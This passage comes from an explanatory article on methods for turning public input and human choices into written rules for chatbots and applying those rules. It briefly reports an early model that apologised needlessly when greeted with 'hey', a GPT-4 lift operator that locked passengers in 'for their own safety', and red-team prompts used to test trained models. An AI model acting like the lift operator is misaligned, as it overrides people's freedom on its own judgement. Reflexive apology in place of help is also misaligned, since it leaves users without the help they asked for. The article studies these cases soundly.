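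where card 2 is the wiser of the two. Together, these results make up the *moral graph*, which a model could use to find the wisest values for the situation it faces.

The cards can make a conflict look easier to resolve. No reply to the girl can satisfy both someone whose rule is "pro-choice" and someone who wants her to follow the word of her religious leader. But a single reply could follow two of the study's cards, one about encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda and another about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

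Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts. They found that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not designated anyone an expert.

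Unlike the merged rules, a moral graph keeps the context of each judgment, and the participants themselves decide which value should come first. But the definition of a value limits what they can contribute. Some people want the chatbot to tell the girl that abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues classify being "pro-life" as an ideological commitment, not a value, so the interviewer has to look for a criterion behind it. This may uncover something the person cares about more deeply, or it may just leave out what the two sides disagree about.

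High satisfaction with the process does not show which of these happened. The researchers left training a model for future work, so participants could not judge a chatbot that used their graph.

### Chain of Alignment

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) ask the public for objectives and leave the rules to experts. They argue that people's opinions about a rule mix what they want with what they expect the rule to do. Their example is Alice, who wants a chatbot to help a user survive a health crisis. She prefers the replies she thinks will improve the user's chances, but she has no medical expertise, so her choices may work against her aim.

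*Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that people making rules for the future do not know enough facts and have not fully settled their aims. Chain of Alignment assigns the factual problem to experts and the question of aims to the public.

Konya and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of mental-health prompt, ranging from requests for information to emergencies. About 300 members of the US public submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that the chatbot should respect. Only about ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted the missing votes. The researchers scored each statement by its support in the demographic group that favoured it least. GPT-4 turned statements that scored above roughly 50 per cent into draft objectives, which seven mental-health experts revised.

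About 300 more members of the public then voted on the revised text, a check that Collective Constitutional AI did not have. To pass, an objective needed more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the group that supported it least. The researchers call these cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary".

The final sets of objectives had 96 to 98 per cent support overall, and at least 92 per cent in every demographic group. An earlier process that asked the public about a full mental-health policy reached 76 per cent. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher for the objectives because people can share an aim while disagreeing about how to achieve it. But one objective, that the user "avoids impulsive actions", leaves almost everything about the chatbot's behaviour to whoever writes the rules.

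The experts and GPT-4 wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of prompt. Many, such as "Never tell a user that a recommendation 'will' improve their symptom(s)", were far more specific than the public rules in Collective Constitutional AI. Several experts assessed whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. For each objective, the researchers subtracted the share of experts who expected the rule to hurt from the share who expected it to help. The average of these differences became the rule's weight, *w*. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 and averaged 0.35.

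A language model, GPT-4o, then gave each response a score *s* for each rule, from −1 if the response broke the rule to 1 if it followed it. The overall score was

sum of (*w* × *s*) / sum of *w*,

taken over all the rules for that kind of prompt. If a response follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5. Even a rule that begins with "Never" is therefore not an absolute prohibition, because a response can make up for breaking it by following other rules.

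These scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well 65 responses served the objectives, and they separated positively rated responses from negatively rated ones almost perfectly. Giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation only to 0.83, so the weights made little difference in this small sample.

No members of the public rated the responses, so the test measured only agreement with professionals. That would be enough if the rules were only predictions, but some also involve value judgments. For example, under one rule, the chatbot should avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling users to break up with their partners. If a user's partner is violent, many people might want the chatbot to give that advice anyway. Mental-health expertise alone cannot settle how far to respect the user's autonomy in such a case. Konya and colleagues avoid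 a public vote on the rules because it would bring back Alice's problem, but without one, the public cannot correct the experts' values.

### What became of the public rules

Anthropic adopted at least one idea from the public constitution. In the model card for its Claude 3 models, a March 2024 document on how it trained and tested them, Anthropic reports adding a principle to encourage respect for disability rights and credits the research on Collective Constitutional AI. The public list had a rule about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, and Anthropic's 58 principles had no close match for it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the model trained on the public rules was also less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. But Anthropic decided which idea to adopt, so the public's role was closer to giving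 advice than to making the rules.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants instead of listing separate principles. Anthropic staff wrote it, with feedback from outside experts and from Claude models. Huang and colleagues had used the template "Choose the response that..." to make the public's statements match the short rules of the old constitution, and a new public process would no longer have that reason to use it. But votes on one-line statements do not include reasons, so anyone who turned them into a document like the new constitution would have to ask the public for its reasons or make them up.

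## Inferring written rules from people's choices

Collective Constitutional AI asked people to put their wishes into words. In other projects, people choose between concrete replies, and a researcher or a language model then writes a rule that would explain their choices. This makes the participants' task easy and still produces readable rules, but none of the wording comes from the participants.

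### Many rules fit the same choices

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators compared chatbot replies and wrote down their reasons. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies admit to not understanding and politely ask for clarification. The annotator slightly preferred the longer one, which names the two nonsense words and asks what they mean.

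The annotator chose the more detailed reply because the shorter one had asked the user to rephrase the message in English, which the annotator found dismissive and a little snarky. A faithful rule would therefore be about tone. Someone who saw only the choice might instead infer a rule in favour of detailed replies, although detail played no part in the annotator's reasons.

More choices eliminate some explanations, but a useless rule can easily match a few choices by luck. Suppose a language model proposes 400 rules for a person who has made nine choices, and each rule is useless, with a one-half probability of matching any choice. The chance that a rule matches at least eight of the nine is 10/512, or about 2 per cent, so on average about eight of the 400 rules will look excellent. Researchers can identify these lucky matches by testing the rules on choices that were not used to write them.

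That test does not help when two qualities always occur together. If the longer reply is also the more considerate one in every pair, "choose the longer reply" and "choose the more considerate reply" predict the same choices, however many pairs people judge. The two rules lead to different choices only later, when a chatbot has to choose between a short, kind reply and a long, rude one.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

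Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the task as a form of compression. They look for a constitution *c*, with at most *n* rules, that maximises

agreement(people's choices, choices that model M makes when it follows *c*).

M is a language model acting as the executor, and agreement is the percentage of identical choices. Because the definition depends on M, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

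For each comparison, the method first gives a language model the two replies and the person's choice, and the model proposes several rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these proposals are nearly identical, so software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. It then sorts the proposals into a preset number of clusters and keeps one at random from each. If the number of clusters is too small, the method can discard good rules before anyone tests them.

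Next, a language model applies each remaining rule to each comparison, either picking the reply that fits the rule better or marking the rule as irrelevant. The method ranks the rules by their number of correct predictions minus wrong ones. By default, it also drops any rule that is relevant to less than 10 per cent of the comparisons. The top *n* rules become the constitution.

With 1,000 comparisons, a rule that applies to 600 and predicts 57 per cent of them correctly scores 84, which is 342 right predictions minus 258 wrong ones. A rule that applies to 90 and is always right would score 90, but the method drops it because it applies to less than 10 per cent of the comparisons. This minimum is meant to remove rules that are too specific to be useful for new cases. It could also remove a rule about self-harm that everyone in the sample followed, because few conversations involved self-harm.

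In the final step, a language model receives the whole constitution and predicts choices that the earlier steps did not use. The share it gets right is the *reconstruction accuracy*. Since each comparison has two options, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

### What the inferred rules could predict

Findeis and colleagues ran their experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. They first invented three datasets of 30 comparisons each, so that they would know the correct rules. The rules for one dataset were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The inferred constitutions often came close to the original rules.

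To test the method on real people's choices, the researchers used AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons, each judged by four annotators. They took the majority choice for each comparison, inferred a constitution from 65 comparisons and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the constitution than with a simple request to pick the better reply. Its earlier training had probably given it much the same preferences as the annotators, so the written rules added little.

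The researchers then reversed every choice in the dataset, so that the rejected reply counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o's choices matched 27 per cent of these reversed choices without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. With 324 comparisons for each half of the experiment, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing when given the same constitutions, while models from Anthropic's Claude family followed the constitution they received better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

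The reversal shows that a short list of rules can make a capable model choose differently from how it normally does. But the list was not an especially accurate summary of the reversed choices. A model that normally agrees with 27 per cent of them would agree with 73 per cent if it followed a single instruction to do the opposite of what it normally does. The inferred constitution produced less agreement than that.

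The researchers also wrote constitutions for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and for two groups in the PRISM dataset. The members of one group, all born in the same region, had ranked a model called Mistral-7b unusually high, and the inferred rules suggested that they liked its concise replies. Each constitution predicted the choices of its own user or group better than those of the other user or group. But the two users had made only 9 and 12 choices, and the groups supplied 30 and 80 comparisons. This was too little data to set any aside for testing, so the researchers tested the rules on the same choices they had used to write them. Some of the apparent differences between people could therefore be due to chance.

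The method is better supported as a way to find hidden habits in a large dataset. GPT-4o mini proposed 400 rules based on 1,000 comparisons. The researchers selected those that suggested a bias and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. The figures below show how often some of these rules predicted the choice correctly when they were relevant.

| Choose the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
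|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| provides a numbered list | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| puts neutrality above information | too few cases | 41% | 58% |

The first rule described people's choices noticeably better than chance in two of the datasets, though it is hard to imagine anyone proposing it in a public vote. Findeis and colleagues warn that such a rule only correlates with the choices and that annotators may never have consciously followed it. They may have preferred longer replies because those contained more of the facts they wanted. Someone cleaning up a dataset can use the rule as a warning sign, but a developer who put it in a constitution would be instructing a model to copy a possible weakness in people's judgment.

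### OpenAI's public input project

OpenAI used people's choices to revise rules it had already written. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes how the company compared this document with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

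Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour. One sample prompt, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, is a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language allowed. For each prompt, participants ranked four replies. OpenAI generated three of them to cover a range of realistic opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants also gave reasons for their rankings, scored a set of ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

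To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem before answering) that ranked the same four replies according to the document. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time on average. Four replies form six pairs, so if the figure counts pairs, a typical participant disagreed with the ranker on roughly one pair, compared with an average of three for a random ranking.

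The 80 per cent agreement does not show that the public approves of the Model Spec's text. OpenAI points out that the document leaves a lot open. For example, the statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum has several possible interpretations, each leading to a different ranking. OpenAI had also trained the underlying model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. In the AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4o matched people's choices just as well without a constitution. A ranker without the Model Spec might also have agreed with the participants fairly often, and the difference between its score and 80 per cent would better measure what the text contributed.

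Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To locate them, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade each conversation's relevance to each part of the Model Spec from 1 to 5, and counted only those graded 5.

### From disagreements to proposed changes

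OpenAI tried two ways of revising the Model Spec to address the largest gaps. One was a fully automated loop, in which a reasoning model analyzed the rankings and reasons in cases of disagreement and proposed changes. The ranker then applied each revised version, and the loop kept the changes that brought the ranker's order closer to the participants'. One variant gave the model large batches of conversations to help it detect broad patterns, and another gave it one conversation at a time to help it detect subtle ones. The two variants produced substantially overlapping proposals.

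In the human-first loop, a researcher read the participants' preferences as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then classified each participant's written reasons as supporting, contradicting or not addressing the intention behind a change.

The researcher noticed things the automated loop missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to consider an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read everything if many more people take part. The automated loop can handle more participants, but it depends on how the ranker interprets the Model Spec. If the ranker misreads a good rule, the loop may try to fix the rule, and a different underlying model could lead to different changes. In both loops, a model also helped decide which proposals counted as successful.

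OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something its principles already supported, from changes of principle. Reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the data could not show. They asked, for instance, whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, and whether the model could reliably identify a user's intent.

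One of the changes OpenAI adopted concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the wording before and after. The earlier wording is close to the February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a specific politician, party or campaign. The new wording appears in the October version, which allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its topic. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group for manipulative purposes.

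Under the new wording, whether a request is acceptable depends on its intended audience, and the wording no longer mentions persuasion. It is clearer but probably changes few replies. Both versions give the same example of an acceptable request, a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election.

Many participants also wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused, citing the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. The October version still tells the model not to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate, it can offer general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but not tailored persuasion, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

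A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI deferred allowing it until it had done more research and product development. OpenAI had already said in the February version of the Model Spec that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts.

In all three cases, OpenAI kept the policy direction it had before the survey. Participants helped clarify an existing permission and supported a plan the company already had. On tailored political content, many participants wanted something the company opposed, and the company kept its position.

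OpenAI had a reasonable argument for that refusal. Participants judged one reply at a time, and one letter to one voter may seem harmless. The danger comes from millions of such letters, which participants could not see by ranking four replies. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh trade-offs of this kind, such as allowing erotica against protecting children. But that is a reason to tell participants about the risk and ask them again. Without a second round, we cannot know whether they would have agreed with the company or accepted the danger.

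### Rules based on people's reasons

Grounded Constitutional AI, a method from Bell and colleagues, extends Inverse Constitutional AI in two ways. First, when a language model infers rules from comparisons, it uses the annotators' written reasons instead of guessing why they made their choices. Second, the method adds rules taken from people's general statements about how AI should behave.

For the first kind of rule, the researchers used HelpSteer2. GPT-4.1 mini turned the reasons for each choice into general principles, and software grouped similar ones. Instead of picking one principle at random from each cluster, a language model summarised the five closest to its centre. Another step tested each summary against the original choices, using the score

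correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9).

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises rules that rarely apply. A rule that is right in all nine of its relevant comparisons scores 9/18, or 0.5, while one that is right in 60 out of 91 scores 60/100, or 0.6. Unlike the 10 per cent minimum in Inverse Constitutional AI, this penalty does not automatically exclude rare rules.

The second kind of rule came from PRISM, whose participants, before chatting with any model, had described the principles they wanted AI to follow. A language model split each description into separate principles. The researchers then grouped these into clusters of at least three, using a method meant to keep different groups of values represented, and ranked the clusters by how close together their members' embeddings were. They used this closeness as a rough stand-in for consensus, but it partly measures how similarly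 people phrased an idea, so three people who wrote nearly the same sentence about friendliness could outrank fifty who described fairness in different words.

The researchers added this second source because comparisons show little about qualities that all the replies share. If a model has already learned to be polite, both replies in a pair are usually polite, so choosing between them can't show that politeness matters. Safety also seldom comes up in ordinary conversations. In a keyword count, words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 per cent of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 11.5 per cent of the PRISM statements. For safety, the figures were 2.5 and 10.7 per cent.

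The final constitution had ten rules, five from each source. Bell and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to produce another ten-rule constitution from the same HelpSteer2 comparisons, then asked 51 people to compare the two constitutions.

| Question | Preferred Grounded | Preferred Inverse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI behaviour in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
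| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The researchers report win rates from 71 to 96 per cent, excluding ties. With ties included, only about half of the participants rated the Grounded constitution higher on coherence or on acceptability to a diverse community. Its lead on the two overall preferences was large with or without ties.

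When another 50 people rated rules from both lists one at a time, the advantage disappeared. The Inverse rules had slightly higher averages on all nine questions, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The two lists suggest an explanation. One Inverse rule is about giving a detailed, well-explained answer, another is about detailed, informative content, and several others are also about clarity or elaboration. Each is sensible by itself, but none of the ten mentions harm or bias. The Grounded constitution has one rule against false or harmful information and another in favour of impartiality. People who rate a single rule cannot notice what is missing from the rest of the list. Any public vote that accepts or rejects statements one by one has the same weakness.

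### What reasons add

The survey does not show that people's reasons made the rules better. Half of the Grounded constitution came from general statements of values, a source the Inverse constitution did not have. Across the two questions about overall preference, 70 of the 102 written explanations mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured the Grounded list. The PRISM statements covered these subjects much more often than the HelpSteer2 reasons did. To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers would have to infer two constitutions from the same comparisons, one with the reasons and one without, and add nothing else to either.

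The same problem affects the comparison of trained models. Bell and colleagues used each constitution to train a copy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the Grounded model's replies and 37 per cent of the other's. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. A list that mentions harm seems to produce a safer model than one that does not, but the comparison gives little evidence on whether reasons are a better source of rules than choices.

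The flurk example remains the best argument for collecting reasons, because one sentence from the annotator ruled out an explanation that seemed plausible from the choice alone. OpenAI's researchers could also use reasons, in addition to the rankings, to check their proposals.

But people do not always know why they chose as they did, and some reasons are embarrassing to give. An annotator swayed by length is more likely to write that a reply was thorough than that it was long. A rule based on that reason would favor thoroughness, even though the annotator also rewarded padding. The written reason may be the better guide to what the annotator wants from a chatbot, but it would hide the bias that Inverse Constitutional AI is good at finding. Researchers who collect both choices and reasons can look for conflicts between them.

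### Going back to the participants

OpenAI admits that it did not check its final proposals with the participants and may have misinterpreted their views. It says that finding the right answer would require asking people directly about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. Bell and colleagues likewise describe their method's output as a set of candidate rules that stakeholders should discuss and ratify, since the scores apply to rules that no stakeholder has seen.

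A vote on the finished rules, like the one Konya and colleagues held on their objectives, would be less useful for choosing between rival explanations of the same choices. Most people would presumably approve of both "be detailed" and "be considerate", so the flurk annotator might vote for both, even though only one explains their choice.

To distinguish between the two rules, the researchers could write a long, dismissive reply to the flurk message and a short, considerate one, and ask the annotator to choose again. The rule about detail predicts that the annotator will choose the long reply, and the rule about tone predicts the short one.

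## Applying written rules in training and at run time

Whether people write the rules or a language model infers them from people's choices, a developer has to connect the rules to a chatbot before they have any effect. The developer can use the list in training, so that the chatbot learns habits from it, or have a model read the list at run time for each new case. Both routes need an executor to apply the rules and make the many decisions the list leaves open.

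### From one rule to a trained chatbot

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written rules in training. Suppose a prompt reads, "I've lost the key to a padlocked shed. How do I pick the lock?" In the reinforcement learning phase, the model produces two replies, one that gives instructions and one that politely refuses.

A program then draws one rule at random. If it draws the rule in Anthropic's published list that favours the response "as helpful to the user as possible", the judge model will probably choose the instructions. If it draws the rule against encouraging or assisting unlawful acts, the judge model may choose the refusal, because the user never said who owns the shed. Each choice adds one comparison to the training data.

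The developers train a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, on many such comparisons. The reward model receives the prompt and the replies but not the rule, so it learns a kind of average over the rules. If the program draws three rules equally often, each rule has, in effect, one vote. When two of them favour the instructions and one favours the refusal, the instructions win two thirds of the comparisons, and the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores under the Bradley-Terry model is ln 2, or about 0.69.

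However, most of the 75 public rules are irrelevant to padlocks. One favours the response with the least jealousy towards humans, and another the most creative response. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies to the situation, so the judge model has to pick a response even when the rule gives it no reason to prefer either.

Suppose only three of the 75 rules are relevant, and they favour the instructions by two to one. If the judge model chose at random under the other 72, the instructions would win 38 of the 75 comparisons on average, a bare majority. If it tended to prefer refusals and chose them under 60 of those 72 rules, the refusal would win 61 of the 75 comparisons, even though the relevant rules favour the instructions.

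### Training on the public constitution

Huang and colleagues trained two models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model from 2023.

Both models learned from comparisons based on the rules and from the same human feedback about helpfulness. The rule-based comparisons came from a shared set of harmful prompts, which Anthropic had before the public wrote any rules. Huang and colleagues say that using this set for both models was probably a mistake, because some public rules may not have been relevant to the prompts. They noticed the problem too late in the project to fix it.

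The rule about being accessible to people with disabilities illustrates the difficulty. It could guide the judge model if a blind user asked what a chart showed and only one reply described it in words. If the prompt is a request for help with a burglary, the two replies will usually be about equally accessible, and a choice made under this rule will be close to noise. A rule's influence on the reward model therefore depends roughly on

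how often the program draws it × how often the replies differ in the relevant way × how much weight those comparisons get in training.

Suppose the program draws the accessibility rule as often as a rule against violence, but the replies differ in accessibility in 1 per cent of pairs and in their attitude to violence in 40 per cent. The model then has about 40 times as many chances to learn from the rule against violence, even though both rules passed the same public vote and look equal on the published list.

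The weight in the last part of the formula caused a more visible failure. When someone typed "hey", an early model replied, "I apologize, upon further reflection my previous responses were inappropriate and harmful". A large share of the comparisons used to train the reward model were about harmlessness, so it rewarded harmless replies far more than helpful ones, and even an unneeded apology is about as harmless as a reply can be.

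The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. In simplified form, training minimises

error on helpfulness comparisons + *w* × error on harmlessness comparisons.

Suppose 300 harmlessness comparisons favour a cautious style of reply and 100 helpfulness comparisons favour a direct one. If each harmlessness comparison has a weight *w* of 1, the cautious style has 75 per cent of the total weight and scores higher. If *w* is 0.25, the cautious style has 75 out of 175, or 43 per cent, and the direct style scores higher. Changing *w* can therefore change the preferred style even when the rules and judgments stay the same.

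Huang and colleagues chose the new weight based on human evaluations of the models. This was sensible, because a chatbot that apologises needlessly is of little use, but it meant that a setting outside the constitution determined how much the public's rules against harm counted. The public had endorsed both helpfulness and harmlessness without voting on the balance between them. The researchers write that the weighting mattered much more than they had expected, and that they might not have managed the training without working closely with the method's original developers. A citizens' assembly checking how a company had applied its constitution would need similar help, as well as access to the prompts and the weights.

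### Reading the rules at run time

Developers can also use the written rules after training. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, they teach a reasoning model its safety rules so that it can recall the relevant ones and work through them before it replies. A policy classifier is a separate model that reads a written policy and checks messages or replies against it. OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker similarly ranked replies according to the Model Spec.

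Editing a classifier's written policy can change its next decision, whereas editing a constitution used in training has no effect until the developers retrain the model. A bad rule is therefore easier to correct when it is applied at run time, although a vague rule is still just as vague.

An example from He and colleagues uses GPT-4, by now an old model. They told it to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and lock them in for their own safety. After being told that some time had passed, it released them because further confinement might do more harm than good.

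The public constitution includes a rule that closely follows Asimov's first law. Most people who agreed with it probably did not expect it to justify imprisonment, but its wording does not rule that out. GPT-4 had to decide whether infection or confinement was the greater harm, and its answer changed over time.

### Discoverer, annotator and executor

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, published in June 2026, measures how much the results depend on the model or procedure that applies the rules. It divides Inverse Constitutional AI into three roles. A discoverer proposes rules. An annotator, here a model rather than a person, applies each rule to each pair of replies and votes for reply A, reply B or "not applicable". An executor then makes the final choice.

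The researchers used comparisons from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They ran each dataset with six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat), which gave 18 combinations. For each combination, they selected 30 rules and gave the same rules to several executors.

One executor was a model judge that read the whole list and both replies, then chose a reply. The others used only the annotator's votes. Majority vote counted them, and priority vote used the applicable rule that had been most accurate in training. The researchers also trained a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the votes, and LightGBM, which combines many such trees. The table shows average results on comparisons not used in training.

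| Executor | Matches people's choices, original rules | Matches people's choices, refined rules | Agrees with model judge, original rules | Agrees with model judge, refined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

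With the original rules, the model judge and the majority vote chose the same reply in 73.4 per cent of cases. Given their accuracies, the two would have agreed in about 53 per cent of cases if their mistakes had been unrelated, so they clearly tended to make mistakes on the same cases. But in about one comparison in four, the winning reply depended on which of the two the researchers used.

The judge's higher accuracy does not mean that it followed the rules better. A majority vote can only count votes, while a model judge can ignore a silly rule, fill in a missing one or fall back on its own preferences. The researchers therefore argue that some of the accuracy comes from the judge rather than the constitution, which is consistent with GPT-4o's earlier success on AlpacaEval without a constitution.

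Many of the original rules were also poorly suited to a vote because they rarely applied. One favoured "more specific hashtags", and another favoured avoiding unnecessary spacing. In one combination, at least half of the 30 rules applied to no more than two of the 520 training comparisons. The researchers had also chosen the rules to maximise the majority vote's accuracy in training. That accuracy fell from 69.5 per cent in training to 60.7 per cent on new comparisons, which suggests that some of the rules had fitted the training data by luck.

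### What refining the rules changed

To get better rules, the researchers tested each candidate on up to 100 comparisons and discarded rules that rarely applied or were barely better than chance. If a rule was only moderately accurate, a model rewrote it using examples of where it had worked and failed.

Many refined rules contain exceptions. For example, one favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". This exception settles the conflict between detail and brevity, so the executor doesn't have to. Such exceptions may partly explain why the majority vote came within a percentage point of the model judge's accuracy, and why the two agreed more often. Agreement rose from 73.4 to 78.4 per cent, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

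Such exceptions make the rules easier to apply, but here a model wrote them to fit past choices. That would be a drawback in a public constitution, because people who had voted for "give concrete details" would not have voted on when to stop giving them.

The two tree methods show how hard it can be to write out an executor's logic in full. A priority order over 29 rules needs a tree with at most 59 endpoints, since the tree checks each rule in turn until one applies. A majority vote needs far more. Even if every rule votes for A or B, the tree can only answer A once it has found 15 votes for A. At most 14 votes are then unchecked, so each endpoint covers at most 2¹⁴ voting patterns. A wins in 2²⁸ patterns, so the tree needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, endpoints for A alone. Anyone who wants a readable decision tree is therefore pushed towards a priority order, whether or not the people behind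 the rules wanted some of them to take precedence.

### When models read the same rule differently

Agreeing on an executor would not be enough, because the annotator's votes also depend on the model. The researchers had all six models apply the same sample of rules. When two models both judged a rule applicable, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time for original rules and 73.0 per cent for refined ones, so refining the rules hardly improved agreement.

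A single model applying the same rule twice gave the same result only 80.5 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement between models may come from inconsistency within each model. The weaker models also lower the average. On the original rules, the ten pairs without GPT-5.4-nano agreed about 75 per cent of the time, and the three pairs among DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed about 79 per cent. The leading models of late 2026 might do better, but it is still a problem for a company that uses both a cheap model and an expensive one if the two apply the same rule differently.

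Rules written by people might be clearer than these, which came from a model's guesses about people's choices. He and colleagues tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's original constitution, turning each into a requirement such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five open models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether replies in real conversations complied.

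For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This measure is rather demanding, because even if each judge independently had a 90 per cent chance of giving the usual verdict, the five would disagree 41 per cent of the time. But for two rules, one about equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, the judges disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations. By the same calculation, that corresponds to each judge having only about a 68 per cent chance of giving the usual verdict.

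### Why a list is not yet a decision procedure

A decision procedure must give an answer for every case, but a list of rules gives one only when the applicable rules agree. Even a short list leaves much undecided.

Suppose there are three rules, and each can favour reply A, favour reply B or not apply. Together they give 27 combinations. In seven of these, at least one rule favours A and none favours B, so the list supports A. In another seven it supports B. In the other 13, the rules conflict or none of them applies. An executor still has to choose A or B in each of those 13 cases, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible executors. All of them follow the rules whenever the applicable rules agree, so each could be described as applying the same constitution.

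The request about the padlock shows how reasonable executors can produce different results. Suppose the possible replies are now the instructions, the refusal, and advice to call a locksmith and have proof of ownership ready. Three rules from the public constitution apply.

- The rule about being as helpful as possible favours the instructions.
- The rule about respecting human autonomy also favours the instructions, since they leave the decision to the user.
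- The rule against assisting unlawful acts favours the refusal, which gives a burglar nothing to work with.

| Executor | Basis for the decision | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two of the three rules favour it | Instructions |
| Fixed priority, with unlawful acts first | The highest-ranked rule favours it | Refusal |
| Model judge | It does fairly well under all three rules | Locksmith |

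The model judge in this example picks a reply that none of the rules ranks first. Many people would think it the best of the three, since an honest owner gets into the shed and a thief probably does not. But the judge had to come up with the idea of a compromise and decide how much inconvenience to an honest user was acceptable. Another judge might find the user's story plausible and favor giving the instructions.

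The majority vote is easier to check, but its result depends on how the organisers merged similar statements, because each rule gets one vote. If the public list had separate rules against burglary, trespass and property damage, the refusal would win by three votes to two.

A fixed priority order avoids that problem, but somebody has to set it. The June 2026 study ranked its rules by how accurately each predicted past choices. That ranking is reasonable for predicting choices but odd for governing a chatbot, because a rule about bullet points could outrank one about self-harm.

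Constitutional AI differs again because the program draws one rule at a time. If all three replies were compared at once, the locksmith reply would come second under every rule and never win. In pairwise comparisons, it would beat the refusal under two rules and the instructions under one. It would still lose to the instructions overall, even though it is the only reply that takes account of all three rules.

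### Adjustable weights

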